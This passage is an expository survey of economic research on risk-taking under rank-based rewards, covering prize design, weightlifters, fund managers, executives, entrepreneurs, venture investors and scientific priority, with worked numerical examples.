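Some laggards do better to give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower competes vigorously if it has a chance of jumping ahead, but drops out if the leader can guarantee staying ahead until the end. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith reached a similar result for competitors who choose how hard to work. As Seel and Strack summarise it, the leader works harder as the lead grows, until the laggard resigns. The laggards in these models can save money or effort by quitting, whereas the laggard in the two-competitor example has nothing to lose.

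A race can also be wasteful when nobody is ahead. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, lets each firm choose the probability that it will make a breakthrough by any given date, with earlier success costing more. Firms then race faster than they would under research plans chosen to maximise the joint benefit after costs. A firm that makes a discovery one day before its rival wins the whole patent, while society gets the invention only one day sooner.

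### Effort and the design of prizes

Employers often use prizes to make people work harder, but risk-taking can undermine this. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) considers a contest in which people choose their effort, which raises their average performance, and their risk, which they can change freely. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risk and make little effort.

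Suppose one competitor works hard enough to raise their average score by one unit, and their score has a standard deviation of 1. A rival who does no extra work but takes risks that give their score a standard deviation of 10 will still win 46% of the time. Once both take large risks, extra work affects who wins so little that neither has much reason to do it.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the person with the most moderate output, which can sustain high effort and low risk. He suggests that this could explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

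The rival who does no work relies on being able to score far below zero. If scores cannot be negative, someone whose average is zero has no room to gamble, so people must work before they can take risks. Effort need not collapse in other models. In *Choosing your own luck*, Kim and colleagues let people add any unbiased noise to their effort. According to Whitmeyer, their main result is that, for a broad class of effort costs, giving all the prize money to the winner produces more effort than any other way of dividing it. In Whitmeyer's own model, where a person's cost depends on the whole distribution of possible results, more unequal prizes make performance better on average but also riskier.

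*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) shows how the division of prizes affects gambling in Seel and Strack's model. Its formulas give the following results for ten players who start with 100 each and can make any fair bets. The total prize money is the same in each row, and players finish with 100 on average.

| Who gets a prize | Range of final totals | Median | Standard deviation |
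|---|---|---|---|
| The winner only | 0 to 1,000 | 2 | 206 |
| The top five, equally | 0 to 200 | 100 | 81 |
| Everyone except the last, equally | 0 to 111.1 | 110.9 | 23 |

When only the winner gets a prize, players take long shots, and half of them end up with almost nothing. If everyone except the last-placed player gets a prize, players choose bets that will probably bring a small gain but carry a small chance of ruin. Fear of elimination therefore makes people take less risk and choose negatively skewed bets instead of positively skewed ones, but they still gamble.

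The best division of prizes depends on what the organiser wants. If the available bets lose money on average, more equal prizes reduce losses by making players stop sooner. If the organiser needs only one excellent result, as in an architecture competition, giving everything to the winner is always best. If the bets are fair, an organiser who wants to raise the fifth-best of ten results should divide the money equally among the top seven.

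When there are several different prizes, people's attitude to risk affects how much they gamble. Nutz and Zhang point out that the same formulas apply if one replaces each prize with its utility. Concave utility narrows the differences between large prizes, so risk-averse people gamble less, as they would if the prizes were more equal.

A taste for rank has a similar effect if people value every step up equally. In a winner-takes-all contest, it works like adding evenly spaced prizes for each place, so the total rewards are spread more equally than the money alone. People who also care about rank would then gamble less than people who want only the money. They could gamble more if they cared mainly about being first.

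Penalties for stopping at the wrong time can also change how players gamble. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2018) models a contest in which a supervisor punishes losers who could have won by stopping at a different time. If the supervisor punishes only those who stopped too soon, players gamble as they would against more opponents. With two players and a penalty as large as the prize, each gambles as if there were three. Punishing only those who stopped too late makes players stop sooner. If the supervisor punishes both mistakes, players gamble as they would without penalties.

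### Weightlifters under pressure

Researchers usually have to infer risk-taking in sport from results, which also depend on effort and skill. In weightlifting they can observe it more directly, because lifters announce each weight before they attempt it. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses data on 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

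Each lifter has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and their final score is the sum of their heaviest successful lift of each type. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because a successful lift adds more to the score but a failed one adds nothing, and each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different stages of the same competition, so the results do not simply reflect stronger athletes' higher ranks.

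Lifters in second place announced heavier weights than those in first, and the announced weights kept rising until about sixth place. Lifters there announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in the lead, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The difference is 0.9 kg in a simpler estimate that does not account for the effect of earlier results on rank. Below sixth place, the extra risk shrank, and after 17th place lifters took no more risk than the leader.

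The simple prediction that laggards take as much risk as they can therefore fails for those far behind. The two-competitor example suggests a reason. If the leader takes no risk, moving from half risk to full risk raises a laggard's chance of winning by 14 percentage points when the laggard is one unit behind, 2 points at two units and only 0.1 points at three. Even a slight drawback to the extra risk, such as a greater chance of dropping further down the table, could outweigh so small a gain.

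Among neighbouring places, announced weights differed most between first and second and between third and fourth. Medals bring most of the publicity, sponsorship and government rewards, so this pattern suggests that lifters were responding to prizes and not just to a general wish to rank higher. But the pattern could also arise if lifters care about rank for its own sake, and care most about winning gold or reaching the podium.

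Announced weights also varied with the distance to rivals. Compared with lifters who had close rivals both ahead and behind, those with a close rival only ahead announced 1.2 kg more, and those with a close rival only behind announced 1.2 kg less. The lower announcements fit a wish to protect one's place.

Being near the top also made lifters perform worse. An athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to lift the same announced weight when in sixth place than when in first. Announcing 1.8 kg less, as leaders did, would recover only about 2 of those points. A leader who tries to play safe may therefore still face a considerable risk of failure.

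Genakos and Pagliero attribute the difference to psychological pressure. Success rates were also about 13 percentage points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, and 9 points lower among athletes who entered both kinds of event in the same year. Tiredness, closer competition and differences in what a lifter could gain from success did not explain why leaders did worse. Genakos and Pagliero found similar results in competitive diving.

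Evidence from team sports is less consistent. Genakos and Pagliero cite research by Christian Grund and Oliver Gürtler, who found that losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. But *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no extra risk-taking by trailing professional teams in the final stage of two-stage contests. Nor did it find the predicted increase in effort by the leaders or sabotage to protect their lead. Teams do not announce their intended risk as weightlifters do, so a change in tactics could be harder to detect.

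## Risk-taking by fund managers and executives ranked on performance

Mutual funds pool savers' money and charge a percentage of it each year, so a fund company earns more when it attracts more money. Savers choose funds largely by past returns, and they reward success more than they punish failure. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 American share funds between 1971 and 1990. For each year, they ranked the funds against others of the same type and measured how much new money each received the next year. Inflows rose steeply with rank within the top fifth, but below that a better rank brought only slightly more money, and the very worst funds suffered no marked penalty.

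Sirri and Tufano compare choosing a fund to buying a car. Most households cannot evaluate every option, so they rely on advertising, press coverage and familiar brands. Inflows responded to performance most strongly at funds with high fees, which Sirri and Tufano treat as a sign of heavy marketing.

This reward is a rank prize, and the way it rises with rank can make a cautious manager gamble. Suppose a $1 billion fund charges 1% a year. It grows by 8% from new money if it finishes at the 90th percentile, but does not grow if it finishes between the 50th and 70th percentiles. A manager at the 70th percentile takes a bet with an even chance of finishing at the 90th or the 50th. The bet leaves the manager's average rank unchanged but raises the fund's expected fees by $400,000 a year.

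### Do losers gamble in the second half of the year?

Newspapers and magazines publish many of their fund rankings around the end of the year, so researchers usually compare funds' volatility before and after June. Risk shifting means changing how much risk one takes partway through a contest in response to the standings. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for it among 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Mid-year losers increased their volatility later in the year by more than mid-year winners did. Because this result is only a difference between the two groups, it could mean that losers took more risk or that winners took less.

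Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, used inflows from 1982 to 1992 to estimate when a fund's return so far gave its manager a reason to add or reduce risk. They then compared the shares each fund held in September and December, and found that managers had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in line with these incentives. Holdings are useful evidence because managers choose them, whereas a fund's volatility also depends on the market.

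Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the difference between losers and winners disappeared in daily data. Monthly data provide only six returns for estimating volatility in each half of the year, while daily data provide more than a hundred. The monthly estimates were also biased, because one day's return helps predict the next. If good days tend to follow good days, monthly returns vary more than daily returns would suggest, and a change in this tendency can look like a change in the manager's risk-taking.

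Sorting funds by their mid-year returns can also mislead. In a rising market, risky funds are more likely to be ahead in June. If their volatility then falls back to normal, their managers appear to be protecting a lead. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Wang, 2024) reports that Christopher Schwarz corrected for this bias in 2012 and again found that mid-year losers increased risk.

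### Why winners might take more risk

All these tests assume that competition for rank makes losers gamble and winners play safe. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) shows that it can do the opposite. In its basic model, a large number of risk-neutral managers choose between a risky share and a riskless bond with the same average return. They can't borrow money or bet against either asset. Inflows depend on how far a fund finishes above or below the industry average, and they rise faster the further ahead it is. A fund therefore gains more inflows from a big lead than it loses from an equally big shortfall, so managers want their returns to differ from the average as much as possible.

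Suppose every fund started the year with $100 million, and by June they are spread evenly between $80 million and $120 million. About half the industry's money is in the share, so if the share rises by 10%, the average fund gains $5 million. A fund with $120 million gains $12 million if it holds only the share and nothing if it holds only the bond. Relative to the average fund, it gains $7 million with the share and loses $5 million with the bond. It chooses the share because that changes its relative position more. A fund with $80 million gains $3 million relative to the average with the share and loses $5 million with the bond, so it chooses the bond. Winners end up with the more volatile portfolios because they have more money to expose to the share's movements.

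The losers are also gambling, even though their own returns are steady, because they will move up the ranking if the share falls. Total volatility is therefore a poor measure of how much a manager is risking in the contest. Busse found no sign that losers added more risk than winners, which Basak and Makarov argue is consistent with competition for rank. But if competition for rank can explain the results whether or not losers add more risk than winners, comparing the two groups can't test that explanation.

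### Several rivals and the size of the lead

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, make a sharper prediction that depends on how far ahead the leader is. In their model, funds compete over two periods for a single prize. Each manager can take private risk up to a fixed limit, at no cost and with no effect on the average return. With only one rival, the leader always plays safe in the second period, as in the earlier two-competitor example.

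A leader with two rivals has to beat both, and the chance that at least one of them gets lucky is greater than with one rival. The table shows the leader's chance of winning when the rivals are level with each other and take full risk, which gives each rival's result a standard deviation of 1.

| Size of lead | One rival: play safe | One rival: full risk | Two rivals: play safe | Two rivals: full risk |
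|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 57.0% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 63.8% | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 63.4% |

With two rivals, the leader should gamble if the lead is no more than slightly over half a unit, and play safe if it is larger. With more rivals, the leader needs a larger lead before playing safe. Laggards always take full private risk in the second period. In the first period, all the managers start level and take full risk, since each wants to build a lead large enough to protect.

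If the model is right, laggards cannot add risk later in the year because they are already at the limit. Any change should come only from leaders who are far ahead.

Chen and colleagues tested this with daily returns from 1999 to 2022, covering 58,419 yearly records for funds in 12 style categories. Funds still had an incentive to rank highly, as new money increased the size of the top 5% by nearly 12% over the following year. They defined leaders as the top fifth of each category at the end of June and laggards as the bottom fifth. In a typical year, the annualised volatility of the funds in between fell by 1.981 percentage points from the first half to the second. Leaders reduced theirs by 0.421 points more than the funds in between, and laggards by 0.337 points more. Both differences are small compared with the average volatility of 20%.

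The average for leaders does not show the large differences within the group. The next table compares their volatility from the start of a given month to the end of the year with their volatility from January to June. The changes are in percentage points, relative to funds outside the leading group.

| Rank at the start of the month | From July | From October | From December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
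| 90th to 95th percentile | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |

Funds with the largest leads cut risk the most, as the model predicts. Funds between the 90th and 95th percentiles began to cut risk later in the year, when rivals had less time to catch up and a smaller lead was worth protecting.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that leaders reduced volatility by another 0.631 points for each additional percentage point of lead over the 80th-percentile fund. Their example is a 10-point lead, which would imply a cut of 6.31 points. Such leads must be unusual, because the median leader was only 1.53 points ahead.

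The laggards' behaviour does not fit the model, and those furthest behind cut risk the most. This may be because the riskiest funds tend to finish June at either the top or the bottom. If their volatility then returns to normal, both groups will appear to be reducing risk. The basic regression does not control for volatility in the first half of the year, so it cannot rule this out. But the size of the gap had a noticeably stronger effect on leaders than on laggards, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate choice. The results also persisted after they removed the effects of the market and other common influences on share prices.

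According to Ma and colleagues, Alexander Kempf and Stefan Ruenzi studied competition between funds owned by the same company and found in 2008 that mid-year losers added more risk than winners in large fund families, but winners added more in small ones. The result for small families is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a leader with few rivals should be more willing to play safe.

### Fear of dismissal

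Chen and colleagues suggest that laggards may cut risk because managers who perform badly can lose their jobs. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison studied such job losses among 453 managers in the early 1990s. They counted a manager as dismissed after leaving fund management or moving to a smaller fund, which happened to 15.5% of managers each year. They measured performance as a fund's return above or below what its market exposure would predict.

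For younger managers, the chance of dismissal fell steeply as poor performance improved, but hardly changed once performance was above zero. A young manager with average results therefore has more to lose from bad luck than to gain from good luck. Younger managers were also more likely to lose their jobs if their portfolios differed from those of similar funds, even when performance was the same. Consistent with these incentives, they took less private risk than older managers and held more conventional portfolios.

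The threat of dismissal can also encourage gambling if a manager must reach a particular target. In *The Risk of Outsourcing*, Lee, Patel and Venkatesan studied American share funds from 1999 to 2024, some of which hire outside firms to invest their money. The typical outside firm manages only one such fund, so losing the contract could cost it most of its income. Fund companies were also more likely to close an outsourced fund after poor performance than one they managed themselves.

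Both kinds of fund increased risk most when their mid-year return was close to that of their benchmark, the market index they measure themselves against. This relationship was about twice as strong for outsourced funds. It was still stronger for them when Lee and colleagues compared similar funds, and when they predicted outsourcing from the number of funds a company offered at a fund's launch. A company with many funds is more likely to need outside help, regardless of the risks its managers want to take.

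Bonuses do not seem to explain the difference. Among outsourced funds, managers with performance bonuses shifted risk no more than those without, though bonuses did affect risk shifting at funds managed in-house. Risk shifting was 62% lower at outsourced funds that used at least one of three safeguards: naming the outside firm in the fund's title, choosing a nearby firm, or hiring several firms at once.

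One weakness of the main test is that it treats a fund just above the benchmark the same as one just below it. If keeping the contract depends only on beating the benchmark, a manager just below it should gamble, but one just above it should play safe. A benchmark is also not a ranking, so a manager could gamble to beat an index without caring how other managers had done.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor average performance of outsourced funds to those that shift risk excessively. Ma and colleagues cite similar evidence that, among mutual funds in general, those that shifted risk earned worse returns for their investors.

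### Hedge funds

Hedge funds usually pay managers a percentage of assets plus a share of profits. Most pay the profit share only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, known as the high-water mark. Gadgil and Andrews (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, used confidential regulatory filings to study American hedge funds from 2013 to 2022. Their 10,274 yearly records came mostly from large funds.

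Gadgil and Andrews controlled for volatility in the first half of the year, which Chen and colleagues did not do in their basic regression. Funds in the bottom fifth at mid-year then increased the standard deviation of their monthly returns by 0.4 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and those in the top fifth by 0.2 points. The average standard deviation was 4%.

Hedge funds at both the top and bottom of the ranking therefore added risk, whereas mutual funds in those positions reduced it. The difference in method may partly explain this. For each additional point of volatility in the first half of the year, hedge funds' volatility fell by about half a point more in the second. Without an adjustment for this, the funds at the top and bottom could have appeared to cut risk. Hedge funds also face fewer restrictions and have different pay contracts, so the two industries may really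 behave differently.

In 2001, Stephen Brown and two colleagues found that leading hedge funds reduced risk and lagging funds left it unchanged. They used a commercial database that relies on voluntary reporting and consists mainly of smaller funds. Gadgil and Andrews used filings that large funds must submit, so their data are less vulnerable to selective reporting.

The results for laggards are more consistent from year to year than those for leaders. The bottom fifth added risk in nine of the ten years, although some of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The top fifth added risk in most years but cut it significantly in 2022. That year also strongly influences the overall relationship between rank and risk. Moving from the top rank to the bottom was associated with an increase in monthly volatility of 2.5 points in 2022, compared with an average of less than 0.1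 points in the other nine years.

Laggards borrowed more and changed the types of assets they held. Leaders moved away from what other hedge funds were doing, much as the managers in Basak and Makarov's model try to differ from the average. Laggards added more risk when investors could withdraw their money within a month, and when five large investors owned most of the fund. This suggests that managers were trying to prevent withdrawals, which they could have financial reasons to do even if they didn't care about rank itself. Funds below their high-water mark also increased monthly volatility by 0.1 points more than those above it, but they were responding to their own past performance rather than to their rivals.

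### Promotion contests among executives

Companies create a similar prize for rank when several senior managers compete to become chief executive. The winner receives a large pay rise and the others may receive nothing, so a manager who is unlikely to win may favour a risky project. Chief executives can also compete for better-paid jobs at other firms.

Chen and colleagues cite studies on executive pay and firm risk, including Kini and Williams's *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies* (2012) and Coles, Li and Wang's *Industry Tournament Incentives* (2017). Kini and Williams measured the pay gap between a chief executive and the managers immediately below. Coles, Li and Wang measured the pay gap between a chief executive and the highest-paid chief executive at similar firms. In both studies, firms with wider gaps tended to be riskier.

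This association could also arise if risk affects pay. A risky firm may have to pay its chief executive more because the job is insecure, or because good judgement is worth more there. The pay gap inside the firm would then be wider even if no executive took risks to win promotion. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a change in the pay gap that is unrelated to the firm's own risk. A law that makes it easier for executives to move to competitors might provide one.

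A firm's overall volatility is also an imprecise measure of gambling for promotion. A manager might try to rise above colleagues by gambling on an ambitious project in their own division, which may have little effect on the firm as a whole.

### Did managers want the money or the rank?

A high rank brings fund managers and executives money, job security or promotion, so their risk-taking does not by itself show that they care about rank for its own sake. The experiments with unpaid rankings suggest that some finance professionals do, but studies of real funds rarely separate this concern from the desire for the rewards.

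*Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (Kim, 2019) examines how funds' risk-taking changed when the rewards for high performance shrank. After 2000, savers' money responded less strongly to high performance, although the press and rating firms continued to rank funds. Before 2000, low-ranked funds increased risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. They also shifted risk less when the average fund was doing well and differences between funds were small, conditions in which top funds attracted less money.

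A taste for rank alone would not explain why lagging managers stopped taking extra risk, so Kim's results suggest that the money mattered. The results don't rule out that rank mattered too, because the fund industry may have changed in other ways around 2000, and because a laggard can move up many places without much extra risk when funds have similar returns.

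## Why entrepreneurs and venture investors accept long odds

Fund managers mostly risk other people's money, while people who start businesses often risk their own savings and careers. Several well-known studies found that these founders earn too little to compensate for the risk. Roussanov's theory that business owners want to get ahead of others could explain why they accept such terms, but so could several factors unrelated to rank.

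### What founders and inventors earn

Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, compared the earnings of self-employed Americans with those of employees. The self-employed started with lower earnings, and their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, their median earnings were 35% lower. Hamilton found no sign that less able employees were choosing self-employment. The median results were similar across three measures of business income, but the results for average earnings depended on the measure.

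Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, studied the returns on privately held American companies. Households with at least half their net worth in private equity owned about three-quarters of it, and owners typically held most of their private equity in one company that they helped to run. Only about 34% of new firms survive for ten years. A calculation they cite, by the economists John Heaton and Deborah Lucas, implies that a moderately risk-averse person would need to earn about 10 percentage points a year more than the stock market returns to accept so much risk in one firm. Yet proprietorships and partnerships returned an average 13.1% a year from 1953 to 1999, compared with 14.0% for the stock market.

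*Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (Kartashova, 2014) applied the same method to newer surveys and found that private businesses returned much more than public shares between 1999 and 2007. Their returns were closer between 2008 and 2010. Business owners therefore do not always earn low average returns, although they still bear the risk of holding only one business.

Inventors face longer odds. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Astebro, 2003) followed 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Six of those returned more than 1,400%, but 60% of the 75 lost money, so only about 30 of the 1,091 avoided a loss. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year, which is more than safe assets pay but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities.

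The most extreme payoffs go to founders backed by venture capital firms, which buy part of a young company hoping to sell their stake at a large profit. Hall and Woodward explain in *The Incentives to Start New Companies* (2007) that the standard contract rewards founders only if the company goes public or someone buys it on good terms. They calculated in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010) that founders received an average of $5.8 million from selling or floating their companies. Almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. For a founder with a relative risk aversion of 2, this prospect was worth only slightly more than a safe job.

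A simplified example shows how a venture that pays $5.8 million on average can be worth little to its founder. Suppose someone's savings and future pay are worth $1 million, and founding a company would cost them $250,000 in lost salary. The company has a three-in-four chance of paying them nothing and a one-in-four chance of paying $23.2 million. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/w, and founding the company is worth about $10,000 less to them than keeping the job. Even an unlimited prize would only make them indifferent. With logarithmic utility, founding the company would be as good as having about $1.8 million in total, which is $800,000 more than the job offers. A founder who is only somewhat less cautious than Hall and Woodward assume would thus need no special motive to accept.

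### A long shot that a cautious person will buy

Most of these ventures have positively skewed returns, and cautious people object less to this kind of risk than to other kinds. Suppose someone with $100,000 and logarithmic utility considers three gambles that each break even on average and have a standard deviation of $30,000.

| Gamble | Skew | Most the person would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
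| 10% chance of gaining $90,000, 90% chance of losing $10,000 | Positive | $3,000 |
| Even chance of gaining or losing $30,000 | None | $4,600 |
| 90% chance of gaining $10,000, 10% chance of losing $90,000 | Negative | $13,500 |

The person minds the long shot least because it cannot ruin them, but would still rather avoid it. Concave utility alone cannot explain why anyone would accept a bet that is riskier and less profitable on average than the alternative.

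Concern for rank can change the decision. Suppose the richest member of the person's comparison group has $180,000, and that coming first would add 0.5 to the person's utility, as much as a 65% increase in wealth would. The long shot offers a 10% chance of coming first, which adds 0.05 to their expected utility, while the risk to their wealth subtracts only 0.03. They would now pay up to about $1,800 to take the gamble. They would still refuse the coin toss, because $130,000 would not put them first.

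This result depends on the extra value of being first. If the person valued every step up in rank equally, a jump from the middle to the top could be a poor bet, because people in the middle are often close together and a small loss can drop them several places. For example, if losing $10,000 put the person behind another tenth of the group and winning took them past the whole upper half, their rank would fall by four percentage points on average. Long shots therefore suit people who care mainly about reaching the top, as many did in Shechter and Hardisty's imaginary contests, or who would not fall far if they failed.

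### Optimism and small probabilities

People may also take long shots because they misjudge the odds. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014), in *Skewness seeking*, distinguish two kinds of misjudgment. An optimist gives too much weight to the better outcomes, however likely they are. Someone with "likelihood insensitivity" treats small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

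In their example, a person earns 22 in a job and could start a business that pays 50, 10 or 0 with equal probability. The business pays 20 on average, so someone who judges the odds correctly would start it only if they had convex utility. An optimist might give the three outcomes weights of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25 and value the business at 24.6. Someone who overweights both extremes might use 0.41, 0.17 and 0.41 and value it at 22.4. Either would leave the job, even with linear utility.

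Åstebro and colleagues tried to separate these errors from a taste for risk in an experiment with 148 Canadian students and 131 executives on courses in France. Participants made sets of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one became relatively more profitable with each choice. The riskier lotteries came in three versions, with the same averages and variances but different amounts of positive skew. At low stakes, participants chose the safer lottery 3.9 times out of ten with no skew, 3.4 times with moderate skew and 3.2 times with the strongest skew.

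Åstebro and colleagues then estimated which combination of utility and probability weighting best explained the choices. Neither group had convex utility; the students' was nearly linear and the executives' was concave. At low stakes, the executives were significantly optimistic, while the students showed significant likelihood insensitivity. Age accounted for the difference in optimism. At stakes 20 times higher, optimism was no longer significant, but the evidence for likelihood insensitivity was stronger.

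These results show that people will choose positive skew even when they have no rank to gain, so a preference for long shots is not by itself evidence of concern for rank. But the results do not refute Robson's model, because average winnings were about $3 at low stakes and between $60 and $80 at high stakes, too little to change anyone's place in a real comparison group. Concern for rank could still make utility convex over the sums that a successful company brings.

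The participants also knew the exact odds, whereas founders have to estimate theirs and may overrate their own ability. This error could matter a great deal, because someone who took survival for granted would think starting a company was an excellent investment. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen found that owners whose firms had survived earned an average of 24 percentage points a year more than the stock market, weighting owners by the size of their initial investment.

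### Independence and the option to quit

Hamilton concluded that the self-employed accept lower earnings because they value benefits other than money. In a 1992 census survey cited by Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen, 21% of business owners said that their main reason for starting the firm was to be their own boss. But Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen estimate that to make up for the 10-point shortfall in returns, such benefits would have to be worth $460,000 a year, or 143% of household income, to the median entrepreneur, weighted by the size of their holdings. They do not rule out a benefit that large, and point out that many financial economists give up large salaries to stay in universities.

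Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, found less support for this explanation. They fitted a model of career choice to survey data on almost 7,000 American men. They estimated that only 15% of the men gained anything besides money from self-employment, and that most would have needed substantial compensation to work for themselves. These estimates also reflect practical considerations, such as losing employer health insurance.

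Low earnings in a typical year may also understate what entrepreneurs earn over a whole career, because people whose businesses do badly can go back to a job. Suppose a job pays $100,000 a year. A business has a one-in-four chance of paying $160,000 a year and otherwise pays $70,000, and the owner learns which after the first year. The business pays $92,500 a year on average, so someone who had to stay in it for ten years would expect to earn $75,000 less than in the job. If they could return to the job after one bad year, they would expect to earn $127,500 more over the ten years, and the most they could lose is $30,000.

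Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that earlier studies underestimated the returns because they ignored this option. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, Manso followed 5,415 people and found that almost 52% of spells in self-employment lasted less than two years. People who had ever been self-employed earned slightly more over their lifetimes than those who never had.

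Dillon and Stanton estimate that an average 30-year-old man who entered self-employment and could never leave would earn 6.6% less over his lifetime, after tax, than if he stayed in paid work. If he could switch between the two, he could expect to earn 0.8% more. The option to quit therefore removes the average loss, but the gain is small for a riskier career, so the option may not fully explain why people choose self-employment. It should also appeal to people who care about rank, because it gives them a chance of reaching the top without much risk of falling far behind their former colleagues.

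Founders with venture capital have a similar cushion. Hall and Woodward assumed that a founder earns a flat $150,000 a year until the company is sold or fails. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) found in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* that founders' pay rises considerably once the company has its first product. With flat pay, someone who could earn $400,000 elsewhere would need $1.25 million in savings for founding a company to be worthwhile. When Ewens and colleagues allowed for the rise in pay, the required savings fell to $660,000. For someone who could earn $600,000, they fell from $4.8 million to $3.1 million.

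Ewens and colleagues tested their model using the arrival of cloud computing in 2006, which shortened the time software and internet companies needed to develop a product. The number of founders in these industries who had previously earned more than $225,000 rose by over 70%, but changed little in industries where development times stayed the same. This suggests that the risk of long periods on low pay had been deterring high earners, which would be surprising if they simply enjoyed risk. However, cloud computing also made companies cheaper to start and may have raised the profits founders expected.

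### Looking for rank in the decision to start a company

None of these studies measured whom founders compared themselves with, so they cannot show how much rank contributed to the decision to start a company. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen note that investors can get positively skewed returns from stock options without leaving their jobs. This counts somewhat against rank as an explanation, because people who wanted only a small chance of becoming the richest in their group would not need to start a company. Founders may, however, want the admiration that comes with building one.

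The second fact is that some people who are already rich buy protection against private risk. A newspaper report from 2000 described the growing popularity of contracts that protect top executives against a fall in their own company's shares. One buyer was the media owner Ted Turner, who had more than $9 billion. In Roussanov's model, the richest people are the least averse to private risk and should have little interest in paying to remove it. Robson's model can accommodate these purchases more easily, since people near the top have more rank to lose than to gain.

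A better test would examine what people do when someone they compare themselves with becomes rich. If an engineer's colleague makes a fortune from a new company, the engineer may found one because they have fallen behind, or because they have learned that such companies can succeed. If the colleague inherits the fortune instead, the engineer learns nothing about the odds. If people founded more companies after colleagues inherited fortunes, that would therefore be stronger evidence that they care about relative wealth, provided the colleagues did not finance the companies.

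### How venture investors differ from founders

A venture fund can accept long odds on each company because it invests in many. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, and each company has an independent 5% chance of becoming a great success. The fund then has a 64% chance of at least one great success, while each founder has a 5% chance.

A single company can still determine the fund's result. If ten companies return nothing, nine return the original investment and one returns 31 times as much, the fund doubles its money. That one company supplies $155 million of the $200 million returned, and without it the fund would lose more than half its capital. Returns were similarly concentrated among the inventions Astebro studied, where the average return was positive although most inventions never reached the market. Hall and Woodward's figures for founders are a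 less reliable guide to investors' returns, because investors often have the right to recover their money before founders receive anything, so a modest sale can repay the fund and leave the founder with nothing.

Venture fund managers usually charge an annual fee of about 2% and keep about 20% of any profit. They don't have to cover any share of a loss, so their share of profits works like a stock option and can reward risk even if the fund has no rivals. For example, the manager of a $100 million fund might choose between a plan certain to return $120 million and one with a one-in-five chance of returning $400 million and a four-in-five chance of returning $50 million. Both plans return $120 million on average, but the manager's share of the profit is $4 million under the first and averages $12 million under the second. The difference comes out of the investors' returns.

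A cautious manager may still choose the safe plan. A manager with $5 million of their own and logarithmic utility, for example, would prefer the certain $4 million to a one-in-five chance of $60 million. A reward for high rank can reverse this choice. Before deciding whether to back a manager again, investors often rank the manager's fund by return against others started in the same year and divide them into quarters. Suppose only managers in the top quarter can raise another fund, which would be worth $40 million to them, and only the risky plan can get this manager there. The possible gain then rises to $100 million, and the manager chooses the risky plan even without caring about rank itself.

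The two incentives respond differently to what happens at other funds.

| What happens | Manager's share of profits | Chance of reaching the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| This fund's profit rises and others stay the same | Rises | Rises |
| Every fund's profit rises in the same proportion | Rises | No change |
| Other funds' profits fall and this one's stays the same | No change | Rises |

A manager who cares mainly about their share of the fund's profits therefore has a reason to join a boom in software companies, for example, even if every other fund is doing the same. But joining the boom would not help a manager outside the top quarter of funds move up into it. Like anyone who is behind in a ranking, that manager needs to take risks that the leaders do not share, such as investing in companies that the leading funds do not own.

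## Credit for being first and risk-taking in science

Scientists also compete for a rank prize, although theirs is mainly credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to publish a discovery gets nearly all the recognition for it, and recognition brings grants and promotion. The sociologist Robert Merton described the rule in 1957, but scientists had fought over priority long before then, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did over who had invented calculus. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey suggesting that nearly two-thirds of scientists had been beaten to a result at least once.

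In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) give two reasons for rewarding only whoever makes a discovery first. Society gains little from a repeated discovery beyond an independent check, and it is often impossible to tell how far behind the others were when the first discovery was made.

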